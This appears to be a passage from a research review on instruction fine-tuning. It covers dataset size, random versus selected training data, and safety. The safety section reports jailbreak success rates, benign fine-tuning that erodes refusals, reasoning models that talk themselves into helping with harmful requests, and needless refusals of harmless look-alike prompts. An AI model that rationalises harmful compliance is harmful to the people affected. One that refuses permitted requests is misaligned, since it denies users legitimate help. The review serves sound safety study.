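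Results from the two instruction-following datasets support choosing data carefully. Conifer's prompts contain many conditions of the kind that IFEval checks, while Dolly's are mostly plain questions, such as how to start running. Because Conifer resembles the test more closely, 1,000 of its examples give a higher IFEval score on the fitted curves (56%) than 10,000 Dolly examples (48%).

### Larger public datasets

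Feuer and colleagues compared versions of Llama-3 8B fine-tuned on many public instruction datasets, training some versions themselves and downloading others. They tested the models on 152,380 items from existing benchmarks, grouped into world knowledge (including math, coding and reasoning), instruction following and safety. Dataset size and prompt diversity predicted scores in all three groups better than the method of choosing examples did. Instruction following improved most with size. Only Arena-Hard, the judged test, did not follow the pattern.

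Two of the datasets, Tulu 2 and Magpie, show how far the judged score could diverge from the other scores. Tulu 2 is a mixture of existing instruction datasets. An existing assistant model generated both the prompts and the responses in Magpie.

| Dataset | Examples | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 mixture | 330,000 | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
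| Magpie | 450,000 | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |

The Magpie model scored four times as high on Arena-Hard but did worse on everything else. Magpie is the larger dataset, so this pair goes against the general trend for size.

Feuer and colleagues present the trend as evidence against LIMA, under the heading "More is more in alignment". The evidence is weaker than the heading suggests, because the datasets differ in much more than size. Different teams wrote or generated them, on different subjects and with responses from different models. A dataset that merges many sources will usually be both larger and more varied, so a comparison of public datasets cannot easily separate the effects of size and variety. *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth* (2025) also links performance to the range of instructions in a dataset and the depth of information in them.

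Size alone did not help much when Feuer and colleagues compared specialist datasets. A model trained on Replete Coder, which has 2.8 million examples, scored 5.3% on coding, compared with 18.6% for a model trained on Bagel, a general collection of 4 million. The comparison is imperfect because the Bagel model also had preference training. Among the math datasets, though, NuminaMath has about twice as many examples as MetaMath, and the model trained on it scored four times as high on math (13.0% against 3.3%). The trend for dataset size weakened but kept the same direction when the researchers added models built on Mistral 7B.

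### Changing only the amount of data

Jha and colleagues provide the best early evidence that models trained on a few thousand examples can do well on both kinds of test. They used two open models from MosaicML, MPT-7B and MPT-30B, each with its own Instruct dataset of 56,000 to 60,000 examples. They trained the models on the full Instruct data, on random samples of it and on LIMA's 1,000 examples. They then tested the models on 34 benchmarks covering knowledge, common sense, language, symbolic problems and reading comprehension, and had GPT-4 compare the models' responses to LIMA's 300 test prompts.

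The smaller model did as well on the benchmarks when trained on 5,000 random Instruct examples as on all 59,300, and the larger model did as well with 1,000 as with 56,200. Training on LIMA's examples improved both base models, but they still scored lower than the Instruct models, particularly in reading comprehension. Many of the larger model's Instruct examples consist of a passage with questions about it, while LIMA's set has few such examples.

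GPT-4's preferences were different. The table shows how often it preferred each model to one of the same size trained only on LIMA's examples.

| Base model | Training data | Preferred to the LIMA-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B | 5,000 Instruct examples | 40.9% |
| MPT-7B | All 59,300 Instruct examples | 45.3% |
| MPT-7B | 5,000 Instruct examples plus LIMA's | 65.1% |
| MPT-30B | 1,000 Instruct examples | 20.5% |
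| MPT-30B | All 56,200 Instruct examples | 39.3% |
| MPT-30B | 1,000 Instruct examples plus LIMA's | 46.7% |

The combined sets, of about 6,000 and 2,000 examples, came very close to the full Instruct data on the benchmarks and did better in the GPT-4 evaluation. Over a fairly wide range of tests, this supports the claim that small datasets suffice. But the 1,000 examples that Zhou and colleagues carefully curated were not enough for the benchmarks, while a random sample of the right tasks was, so the claim becomes more about choosing tasks than curating individual examples.

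For the larger model, the tests disagreed in the opposite direction from usual. The benchmarks showed no benefit from training on all 56,200 Instruct examples instead of 1,000. But GPT-4 preferred the model trained on all of them to the LIMA model about twice as often as it preferred the 1,000-example model to the LIMA model. More data apparently improved something in the responses that the benchmarks did not measure, perhaps only their style.

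The benchmarks also left out programming, and many of them consist of trivia-like, multiple-choice questions. Pretraining largely determines how well a model does on such questions, so extra instruction data may have had little effect on the scores. Jha and colleagues trained only one model on each dataset because repeating the runs would have cost too much, and they did not measure how much the scores vary between runs.

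More recent base models have given similar results. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained over a thousand models on samples from ten datasets, including general instructions, code, math and traditional language tasks. For three base models (OLMo, Qwen2.5 and the Japanese model LLM-jp), they compared random samples of 1,000 and 20,000 examples from the same datasets and found that the larger samples did not consistently improve accuracy.

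The apparent conflict with the power law, which predicts large gains in math between 1,000 and 20,000 examples, may come from how the two studies tested their models. Raghavendra and colleagues tested each model on the task it was trained on, while Harada and colleagues tested every model on a dozen benchmarks, most of which had little to do with its training data. Training on Flan also lowered most scores, and there is no reason to expect 20,000 harmful examples to be better than 1,000. More math data could easily improve math scores without giving a consistent advantage across all these combinations of training data and benchmarks.

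The study suggests that adding data without regard to its content is a poor way to improve a model's general abilities. But when every dataset supplied 1,000 examples, LIMA's curated set did not produce substantially larger gains than random samples of Alpaca or UltraChat, a large collection of machine-written conversations. All the base models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and the researchers caution that larger models may behave differently.

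Some recent work still relies on judges alone. *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets* (2025) reports that training Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B on larger instruction sets did not always give better results. Its evidence comes from AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, so the models may have learned things from the larger sets that neither test measures.

A larger dataset normally means more updates to the model, so studies of dataset size must also choose how long to train. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) keeps the number of updates fixed when training on long reasoning traces and, as its title indicates, favors repeating a smaller dataset over using a larger one.

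### How much each ability needs

In *Dynamics of Instruction Fine-Tuning for Chinese Large Language Models*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared abilities directly. They trained Chinese models on equal numbers of examples for ten abilities, from 1 to 1,000 each. Creative writing improved early and then levelled off, while biology, history and code generation were still improving at 1,000 examples. Scores for ethics and role-play hardly changed as the number of examples grew.

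The test had only 100 items per ability, and its scoring limits what some results mean. For open-ended tasks, including code, the researchers checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to a correct response than to versions they had deliberately spoiled, rather than grading the model's own responses. A model could therefore pass and still write programs that do not run, and one that writes much better dialogue after training might show no improvement.

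*How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning* (2023) also found that math, code and general assistant behavior respond differently to more fine-tuning data in LLaMA models. It concludes that a small amount of good data can bring out general assistant behavior, while math needs much more.

Two studies add results from newer models. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to extract overlapping, unique and conflicting information, using between 10% and 100% of the available examples. Most of the improvement came with the first 25%, and the rest added only modest gains. In *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026), a small amount of instruction data was enough to make the code model Qwen2.5-Coder 7B follow instructions. Further training did not reliably preserve that gain, and instruction tuning tended to weaken the model's ability to fill in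 missing code.

The table shows what the evidence suggests for base models of roughly 7 to 30 billion parameters. The amounts are approximate because the studies used different models and tests.

| Ability | What seems to help | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed answer format | About 100 examples | Raghavendra and colleagues |
| Open-ended responses that judges like | About 1,000 examples in a consistent style, with only small gains from more of the same | Zhou and colleagues; Jha and colleagues |
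| Broad factual knowledge | A better base model; more conversations add little, though targeted questions can help | Gudibande and colleagues; Jha and colleagues |
| Reading comprehension | 1,000 to 5,000 examples that include such tasks | Jha and colleagues |
| Following precise conditions | Thousands of prompts that contain such conditions | Raghavendra and colleagues |
| Grade-school math | Thousands of worked solutions, with accuracy still rising at 7,500 | Raghavendra and colleagues; Wang and colleagues |
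| Coding | Coding examples, with slow gains up to at least 10,000 | Raghavendra and colleagues |

A stronger base model needs fewer examples to reach a given accuracy. On the curves that Raghavendra and colleagues fitted for GSM8K, Llama-3 70B reaches about 69% with 1,000 examples, while Llama-3 8B reaches only 62% with all 7,500. Both models continue to improve beyond 1,000 examples, but a team that can afford the larger one may get the accuracy it needs from a dataset too small for the other.

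## Do models trained on small sets pass safety tests?

A model can do well in maths, coding and conversation and still help someone commit a crime. Feuer and colleagues found that safety scores tended to rise with the size of the instruction dataset, but the datasets also differed in many other ways. Better evidence comes from studies that controlled what the training examples contained.

### Thirty sensitive prompts

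Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 training examples demonstrated refusing a harmful request. Zhou and colleagues checked the model's responses to 30 potentially sensitive test prompts. LIMA responded safely to 80% of them, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, for example, but was more likely to respond unsafely when the malicious intent was implied.

The 95% Wilson interval for a share $p$ of $n$ prompts is

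$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z=1.96$$

LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 test prompts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 90% for its rate of safe responses. It responded safely to 6 of the 10 malicious requests, which gives an interval of 31% to 83%, so LIMA might help with anywhere from a sixth to two thirds of such requests.

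Zhou and colleagues report this safety test only for LIMA. The natural comparison would have been Alpaca 65B, which was built on the same pretrained model but fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. Without that comparison, the result is no evidence either way on whether a thousand examples make a model as safe as 52,000 do.

### What a win rate hides

The LessWrong critic's objection that win rates hide rare, bad responses applies to failures to refuse. Suppose assistants A and B respond to 300 prompts, 10 of them malicious. On the 290 ordinary prompts, the judge prefers A 174 times and B 116 times. On the 10 malicious prompts, A helps every time, B refuses every time, and the judge always prefers B. A still wins 174 of 300 comparisons, or 58%. If A had also refused all ten and the two had split those comparisons, A would have won 179, or just under 60%. Helping with every malicious request therefore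 lowers A's win rate by less than 2 points, which is within the test's margin of error of almost 6 points.

This example assumes a judge who always penalizes the harmful response. In Feuer and colleagues' study, however, the overall verdicts of language-model judges tracked style more closely than safety.

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples, then repeated the training with between 100 and 2,000 safety examples added. Each safety example paired a harmful instruction with a safe response from GPT-3.5, usually a refusal. Without the safety examples, 44 of the 50 responses to malicious instructions that the researchers read were unsafe. Adding 100 safety examples lowered the scores from a separate model trained to rate harmfulness, and adding 500 to 1,000 lowered them substantially.

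Adding safety examples to the training data hardly changed AlpacaEval scores. On the 300 prompts that Bianchi and colleagues used, with ChatGPT as the judge, all seven models had win rates between 30% and 34%. The model with no safety examples had the lowest, 30.2%, and the model with 1,000 had 30.8%. The differences among the seven were small enough to be due to chance.

### Refusing harmless requests

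The win rate also did not reveal excessive caution. XSTest is a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples had a win rate of 33%, but it was needlessly cautious on more than half of the 50 XSTest prompts. A safety test needs harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones.

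Bianchi and colleagues found that models that had learned to refuse harmful questions were more likely to comply when a harmful request was phrased as an instruction. They did not test adversarial prompts, which people write to get around a model's refusals.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, measured all three behaviors in pretrained models fine-tuned on 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 safety examples, a total not much larger than LIMA's. They also varied the safety responses, so that some gave a stock refusal followed by a reason and others gave only the reason. The table shows how often the models complied with each type of request. The first two columns give the range across two tests, and the last gives the average over four.

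| Model and safety responses | Direct harmful requests | Harmless look-alikes | Jailbreak-style tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, refusal and reason | 2% | 39–41% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, reason only | 2–6% | 60–71% | 20% |
| Mistral 7B, refusal and reason | 0–1% | 49–55% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B, reason only | 4–6% | 75–77% | 15% |

The first model responded safely to almost all direct harmful requests, but it complied with about a fifth of the harmful requests in the jailbreak-style tests. It also failed to properly answer most of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

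Changing the wording of the safety responses, without adding examples, made a large difference to how many harmless requests the model answered. Kim and Kim attribute this to stock phrases, which seem to teach the model to react to surface cues. Even adding a friendly "Thank you for asking!" to the start of every reason-only safety response cut the share of harmless XSTest prompts that Llama answered from 71% to 44%. Using 15 different refusal statements instead of one raised the share from 39% to 55%. LIMA's training data deliberately used a uniform style, which may help with ordinary conversation, but uniform wording in refusals appears to make a model refuse too much.

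### Harmless data that weakens refusals

Many teams start with an assistant that its developer has already trained to refuse harmful requests, then train it further on a dataset for their own purpose. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, tested whether the model still refuses such requests when the new data contains nothing harmful. The table shows how often Llama-3 gave unsafe responses to 5,000 direct harmful questions and 5,000 adversarial ones.

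| Additional training data | Direct | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 36.7% |
| Singapore culture | 4.1% | 29.0% |
| Python code | 4.3% | 73.4% |
| Science and technology | 3.7% | 57.3% |
| Medicine | 15.3% | 95.8% |

A test using only the direct questions would have missed all the damage from the code and science datasets. The effect is clearest in Llama-3 because the other two models in the study, Mistral and Qwen2, already gave unsafe responses to 94% and 87% of the adversarial questions before the extra training.

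Each of these datasets had more than 10,000 examples, so they were not small. Their format mattered a good deal. When another model rewrote the science answers as structured lists, the adversarial rate after training fell from 57.3% to 32.2%, slightly below Llama-3's rate before training.

The Singapore dataset seems to have done no harm partly because thousands of its answers contain phrases such as "as an AI". Llama-3 gave unsafe responses to 3.1% of the direct questions when trained on Li and colleagues' reformatted version of the dataset, and to 39.3% after they removed the phrases. Data can therefore help preserve refusals without containing any, which makes it hard to say exactly which datasets have no safety content.

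Small reasoning datasets also weaken refusals. The s1.1 models are Qwen2.5 assistants further trained on 1,000 worked solutions to science, maths and puzzle problems. In *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025), the 7-billion-parameter version gave unsafe responses to 80% of the harmful prompts in the StrongREJECT test. Before their reasoning training, it and the other models in the study did so for fewer than 5%. While reasoning, the trained models often invented an innocent explanation for the request, for instance that the user might be a security professional. Yet when asked to classify the same prompts, they labelled at least 95% as unsafe.

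*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared larger models on 1,000 harmful prompts from another collection, BeaverTails. Qwen's 32-billion-parameter assistant gave harmful answers to 16.7% of them. The rate was 60.4% after training on s1.1's thousand examples, but 29.5% after training on LIMO, another small reasoning dataset. A DeepSeek model trained on far more reasoning data gave harmful answers to 50.7%, so the rate did not consistently rise or fall with the size of the dataset. Some of the harmful answers are mild, such as a published example that translates a swear word into Spanish.

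The effect extends beyond maths and science. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) reports that training on logical and commonsense reasoning generally raised misbehavior on two safety tests, although one small model improved on a third.

### Is size the problem?

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained seven chat models separately on five harmless datasets, using 1,600 examples from each and training three times per dataset. Llama-3.1 8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before this training. It complied with between 34% and 59% after training on Alpaca, Dolly or Code Alpaca, but with no more than 1.4% after training on maths problems or medical exam questions.

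The pattern held fairly well across the other models. Alpaca raised harmful compliance by at least 10 points in all 21 runs. The maths problems did so in only one model, OLMo-2 13B, where the increase was 23 to 35 points. Repeating a run with a different random seed typically changed the result by 5 points, and by as much as 26, so a single run is weak evidence about a dataset.

Cao and colleagues also examined the models' internal states. For each original model, they trained a simple classifier on these states to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the retrained versions. Using the states at the end of the user's request, the classifier worked as well as before, even in models that complied with most harmful requests. The retraining had changed how the models responded to harmful requests without removing the information that the requests were harmful.

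Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) extend the "less is more" claim to safety data in *STAR-1*. Their 1,000 examples, filtered from about 41,000, show a model reasoning through a written safety policy before it responds. They compared this dataset with SafeChain, an earlier one with 40,000 examples. The table gives the average share of safe responses on four tests for two of DeepSeek's reasoning models.

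| Safety training | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 45.4% |
| 1,000 random SafeChain examples | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| All 40,000 SafeChain examples | 71.3% | 70.6% |
| 1,000 STAR-1 examples | 90.3% | 93.3% |

Forty times as much SafeChain data added only 4 or 5 points, which supports the saturation claim for that kind of data. STAR-1's lead shows that a thousand examples can beat forty thousand of lower quality, but it leaves open whether a larger set made the same way as STAR-1 would do better still.

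The STAR-1 result has two other weaknesses. The trained models were too cautious, properly answering only 69% of XSTest's harmless prompts, averaged across two models. Adding 915 harmless look-alikes to the training data raised this to 78%, but the average safety rate fell from 94% to 90%. The gain also depends on the model. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) found in *Beyond SFT* that STAR-1 raised a DeepSeek-derived model's safety score by 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny by only 0.02. Granite started out safer but finished behind the DeepSeek model, so it had room to improve. Jia and colleagues suspect that the data suits DeepSeek's models because a DeepSeek model generated it.

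Yong and Bach needed even fewer safety examples. They added 50 from STAR-1 to the thousand examples used to train s1.1-7B and repeated the training. Unsafe responses on StrongREJECT fell from 80% to 5%, with no loss on two reasoning tests. On WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts, the rate fell sharply from 91% but was still 20%.

More data of the same kind would probably not have closed that gap. In a similar experiment with a Llama model, 25% of responses on WildJailbreak were unsafe after training on 50 STAR-1 examples, and 21% were unsafe after training on the full thousand. A different training method, RECAP, reduced the figure to 11%. Yong and Bach conclude that safety data needs adversarial examples as well as plainly worded harmful requests.

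Safety training can also weaken the reasoning ability that the small dataset was meant to teach. When Huang and colleagues trained the larger s1.1 model on 1,000 short refusals after its reasoning training, harmful answers almost disappeared, but its average accuracy on three reasoning tests fell from 63% to 32%. Yong and Bach used fewer, more detailed safety examples and mixed them in from the start. Any of these differences might explain why their model kept its reasoning ability.

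The evidence therefore suggests that models fail safety tests more because their training sets lack safety examples than because the sets are small. Models trained on 20,000 Alpaca examples or 10,000 medical ones failed badly, while a small set with a few dozen or a few hundred safety examples could produce a model that refused nearly all direct harmful requests. This doesn't establish that small sets suffice for safety, because the same models often failed on adversarial prompts or, where researchers checked, on harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. None of these studies compared small and large general datasets on the same pretrained model, with the same proportion of safety examples in each, using all three kinds of test.

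## Does careful selection beat random selection?

The researchers who added safety examples to a training set knew what the model was supposed to learn, so they could pick fifty suitable ones. Choosing from a large general dataset is harder, because it is rarely obvious which of 52,000 examples will help. Researchers have automated the choice in many ways, and in their own tests the selected subsets often beat the full dataset. Random subsets of the same size, which take almost no effort to draw, are harder to beat than the full dataset.

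### Four ways to score an example

In AlpaGasus, Chen and colleagues used ChatGPT to grade every Alpaca example on a five-point scale and kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5.

Instruction-Following Difficulty (IFD) instead measures how much an instruction helps a model predict the response:

$$\mathrm{IFD}(x,y)=\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y)}$$

Here $x$ is the instruction, $y$ is the response and PPL is perplexity. Suppose a response has a perplexity of 8 by itself. If the instruction lowers that to 2, the IFD is 0.25; if only to 7.2, the IFD is 0.9. The method drops examples that score 1 or more, where the instruction did not help, and keeps the highest-scoring of the rest. The theory is that a model has most to learn from responses it cannot yet work out from the instruction. But a response that has little to do with its instruction would also score high. The score is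 also sensitive to small changes in wording. In *T-SHIRT*, Fu, Hamman and Dutta (2025) replaced "average" with "mean" in a request to average four numbers, and the example's IFD dropped sharply.

LESS uses gradients. The gradient for an example describes how each of the model's parameters should change to reduce the error on it. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, describe the procedure. The developer trains the model briefly on a small part of the data and saves copies along the way. A program then works out the update that each training example would cause, compresses it, and compares it with the gradient for a few examples of the target task:

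$$\mathrm{Inf}(x,V)=\sum_i \eta_i \cos\big(g_i(V),\,u_i(x)\big)$$

Here $V$ is the set of target examples, $g_i(V)$ is their average gradient at saved copy $i$ of the model, $u_i(x)$ is the update from training example $x$, and $\eta_i$ is the learning rate. The cosine is 1 when the gradient and the update point the same way. A high total means that training on $x$ should also reduce the error on the target task. According to *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026), training on the 5% of a dataset that LESS selects can match training on all of it.

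*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents RDS+, which also starts from target examples but needs no gradients. RDS+ runs each example through the pretrained model and averages the model's internal states, weighted by position in the text. It measures the similarity of two examples by the cosine between their averages. It then goes through the target examples in turn, adding the most similar unused training example for each, until the subset is full.

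AlpaGasus and IFD rate examples without considering what the model will be used for. LESS and RDS+ require the developer to supply some examples of the target tasks. The methods also differ in several other ways, so comparing them doesn't reveal which difference explains the results. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) therefore examines how a method represents examples separately from how it selects them.

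### The thousand longest responses

A much cheaper method is to select the longest responses. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the resulting model won 46.3% of the time against the LIMA-trained one and lost 28.3%, although the two models' AlpacaEval scores were too close to show which was better.

ChatGPT had graded most of these long examples only 3.5, so AlpaGasus would have thrown them out. Two methods that pick almost entirely different examples have both beaten the full Alpaca set in tests with model judges, so at least one of them must have succeeded for some reason other than finding the best examples.

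Since GPT-4 tends to favor long responses, Zhao and colleagues tried to rule out length as the reason:

- They stopped two rival models from ending a response before the 150th token, which made their responses about as long as those of the longest-response model. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 still preferred the latter.
- With Mistral 7B, they changed the prompts to bring the lengths together. The full-Alpaca model then averaged 197 tokens and the longest-response model 184, and both judges still preferred the longest-response model.
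- They collected 425 human judgments on 100 prompts, telling people to ignore length. The longest-response model won 71% of them.
- On four knowledge and reasoning tests from the Open LLM Leaderboard, the longest-response model scored about a point above the pretrained model's 53.1%.

The first test is weak because a model that must keep writing after it has finished its answer will ramble. The second test is better, and together with the human votes it makes a good case that the longest responses are better training data than the full Alpaca dataset. Even if the 425 votes are only as informative as 100 independent ones, the margin of error is about 9 points.

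However, the length-matched tests compared the longest-response model only with models trained on the full Alpaca set or on AlpaGasus's selections, and the human judges compared it only with the full-Alpaca model. None of these tests included LIMA. Zhao and colleagues point out that the LIMA model and the longest-response model wrote responses of similar length on their five chat test sets. On AlpacaEval, though, the longest-response model's were a third longer. The LIMA model also scored 55.9% on the Open LLM tests, about two points higher than the longest-response model. (Zhao and colleagues left out GSM8K because all the models did badly on it, and HellaSwag because it overlaps with LIMA.) With the larger Llama-2 13B, training on the longest responses did not beat training on LIMA's data in the judged comparisons either. The claim that selecting for length beats LIMA's careful curation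 therefore rests on judges' preferences, mostly in tests of one small model.

Rewriting the responses had a larger effect than choosing them. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo criticize the 1,000 long responses, suggest changes such as more detail or bullet points, and rewrite them. The trained model's AlpacaEval score rose from 3.16% to 6.00%, although its responses became slightly shorter, and its Open LLM average rose to 56.4%.

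The comparison with the full dataset also depends on the choice of training settings, a weakness in much of this literature. Zhao and colleagues trained on each set of 1,000 examples for 15 passes, and on all 52,000 examples for 3 passes with a higher learning rate and a shorter limit on text length. They took these settings from earlier studies, as is common. *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data* (Moon, Seo and Lim, 2025) compared LIMA's data with 1,000 selected Alpaca examples under various training settings, and found that an arbitrary choice of settings could support any conclusion about which dataset was better.

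A thousand long responses also contain more text than a thousand random ones. *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* (Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano, 2026) controlled for this by comparing groups of examples with roughly equal numbers of tokens. The best simple predictor of an example's usefulness was its response ratio, a measure of how much of the text is the answer. The paper measured usefulness by perplexity and a model judge's scores, so the finding may not extend to correctness.

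### Sixty contests with random samples

In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) tested whether selection methods work outside the conditions their developers chose. They trained LLaMA 7B on subsets of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples from each of four datasets: Alpaca, Dolly, FLAN and Evol-Instruct. They picked the subsets with AlpaGasus, IFD, length, or DEITA, which scores quality and complexity and avoids near-duplicates. They also drew random samples three times, for a total of more than 60 combinations.

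On length-corrected AlpacaEval, only DEITA beat random selection on every dataset, and its advantage shrank by nearly 15% when the number of selected examples rose from 5,000 to 10,000. IFD was the best method for choosing 5,000 examples from Dolly and the worst for choosing 10,000. That reversal may be mostly noise. Dolly has only 15,000 examples, so any two subsets of 10,000 must share at least half their examples. Diddee and Ippolito also used only 300 AlpacaEval prompts, which leaves a margin of error of nearly 6 points. But noise of that size would make it hard for a developer to choose a method from one such test.

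How random selection compared with careful selection depended on the benchmark. On MMLU, random selection did worse than every other selection method. On the average of seven tests that included MMLU, it was competitive, especially with larger subsets. The MMLU result means little, because models trained on 1,000 selected examples all scored between 34.3% and 35.4%, and LLaMA 7B scores about 35% before any fine-tuning. On LLMBar, where a model has to recognize which of two responses follows an instruction, training on the full dataset was consistently better than training on any subset, selected or random.

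AlpacaEval and IFEval are both meant to measure instruction following, but their scores were only weakly correlated for the smallest subsets and close to negatively correlated for the largest. A method that scores best on one can easily score poorly on the other.

Diddee and Ippolito also drew random samples from the examples that no method had chosen. Models trained on these samples usually did worst. This is good evidence that the methods recognize useful examples, or at least avoid bad ones. But an ordinary random sample contains enough useful examples that picking only those adds little.

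### A million examples

Alpaca comes from one source, and most of its examples look alike. Developers now usually start from much larger mixtures, so Xia and colleagues repeated the comparison with two of them. OpenHermes 2.5 has over a million examples from 16 sources, including math and code, and WildChat provided more than 440,000 English conversations between users and ChatGPT. They chose 10,000 examples with each of six methods and drew five random samples of the same size. They trained Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B and averaged their scores on reasoning, math, coding, knowledge and instruction-following benchmarks, all with checkable answers.

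| Model and data | Full data | Random, mean (range) | IFD | LESS | ZIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, OpenHermes | 59.7 | 58.1 (57.0–59.3) | 55.1 | 55.5 | 58.8 |
| Llama-3, OpenHermes | 57.2 | 53.0 (51.6–54.0) | 48.7 | 50.8 | 52.9 |
| Qwen2, WildChat | 61.7 | 59.2 (58.5–59.6) | 57.4 | 53.8 | 60.5 |
| Llama-3, WildChat | 54.6 | 53.4 (52.8–54.4) | 53.1 | 53.5 | 54.6 |

ZIP picks examples that are hard to compress together, which favors variety. The full data gave better results in three of the four comparisons and practically the same results as ZIP in the fourth.

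Xia and colleagues compared each method with the random samples using a one-sided Mann–Whitney test, which ranks the scores from both groups together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. The p-values ranged from 0.30 to 0.92, far above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the researchers concluded that no method was better than random.

The test had little chance of detecting a difference between methods because it mixes scores from different benchmarks. The gap between a typical GSM8K score (about 80%) and a typical IFEval score (about 37%) is far larger than any such difference. With the published scores for Qwen2 on OpenHermes, a method that beat the best of the five random samples by two points on every benchmark would still get a p-value of about 0.16.

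Comparing the averages directly is more informative. If the methods were no different from random selection, each would beat all five random samples one time in six, or about 4 times in the 24 comparisons (six methods, two models, two datasets), and would do worse than all five equally often. The methods beat all five random samples 5 times and did worse than all five 10 times. On these mixtures, using one of the six methods was more likely to hurt results than to improve them.

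Part of the reason is that high-scoring examples can resemble one another. The examples IFD chose from OpenHermes had very short instructions, averaging 42 tokens. When Xia and colleagues first sorted the examples into clusters and took the highest scorers from each, most methods improved, and a method based on prediction error gained 3 points with Qwen2 and 5 with Llama-3. But all of the improved versions still scored below the random average. LESS was also at a disadvantage because Xia and colleagues gave it 1,000 random examples from the dataset as its target instead of examples from the benchmarks.

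Selecting by length also did better than the elaborate scores here. Choosing examples by length within each cluster gave Llama-3 an average of 56.2 with OpenHermes data and 55.5 with WildChat data, above every random sample. Qwen2 averaged 58.2 and 58.6, about the same as with random selection or slightly worse. These benchmarks have known answers, so a judge's preference for long responses cannot explain Llama-3's gain. Xia and colleagues suspect that weaker base models benefit more from long texts.

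### How IFD raised one score and lowered the average

Ivison and colleagues chose 10,000 examples from a mixed pool of 200,000, trained Llama-2 7B on them, and tested it on seven benchmarks. For their balanced random samples, they drew equally from each source in the pool.

| Test | Balanced random | IFD | RDS+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.4 | 42.6 | 47.0 |
| GSM8K | 16.6 | 17.5 | 20.9 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 40.7 | 39.1 | 42.7 |
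| TyDiQA (questions in many languages) | 50.7 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 27.9 | 29.1 | 31.8 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 80.6 | 57.9 | 88.2 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.2 | 45.9 | 42.3 |
| Average | 42.2 | 38.7 | 46.4 |

Selecting data with IFD raised the AlpacaEval score by 12.7 points, a large gain, but lowered the average over all seven tests by 3.5 points. AlpacaEval is the only one of the seven that depends on a judge's preference, and the average of the other six fell from 43.7 to 37.5.

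Most of the loss is on SQuAD and TyDiQA, which expect short answers drawn from a passage. A model trained on long, chatty responses may include the right answer in a paragraph instead of giving it alone, so some of the lost points could reflect format. MMLU and BBH also fell slightly, while math and coding rose by about a point. IFD therefore seems to have improved the model's conversational responses without changing its abilities much. Ivison and colleagues explain the results similarly, noting that IFD favors particular sources in the pool and that training on responses from GPT models raises AlpacaEval scores.

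In this experiment, IFD had the highest AlpacaEval score of all nine methods but the second-lowest average, so reporting only AlpacaEval would have made it look like the best method.

### Choosing for a known task

RDS+ beat balanced random selection on every test in the table, and its average was 4.2 points higher. Unlike IFD, RDS+ chose data using examples of the kind of question in each benchmark. Ivison and colleagues gave it tens to hundreds of these examples per benchmark, none of which were test questions, and trained a separate model on the 10,000 training examples it chose. The RDS+ column therefore reports results from seven models, each trained on data chosen for one benchmark. When GSM8K was the target, the method picked more examples with worked reasoning, and for HumanEval it picked more code.

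Selecting examples for relevance is a good way to build a model for a known purpose. It supports a narrower claim than "quality beats quantity", because it doesn't assess how well the examples are written.

The advantage persisted when Ivison and colleagues selected data to train one model for all seven tasks, choosing 326,000 examples from a pool of 5.8 million. RDS+ averaged 50.9, against 47.5 for balanced random selection and 49.5 for Tulu 2, a hand-assembled mixture of the same size. IFD averaged 35.7. Training on the entire pool gave 50.8, so RDS+ matched it with 6% of the data. The random selection scores are averages of three runs, while each of the others comes from a single run.

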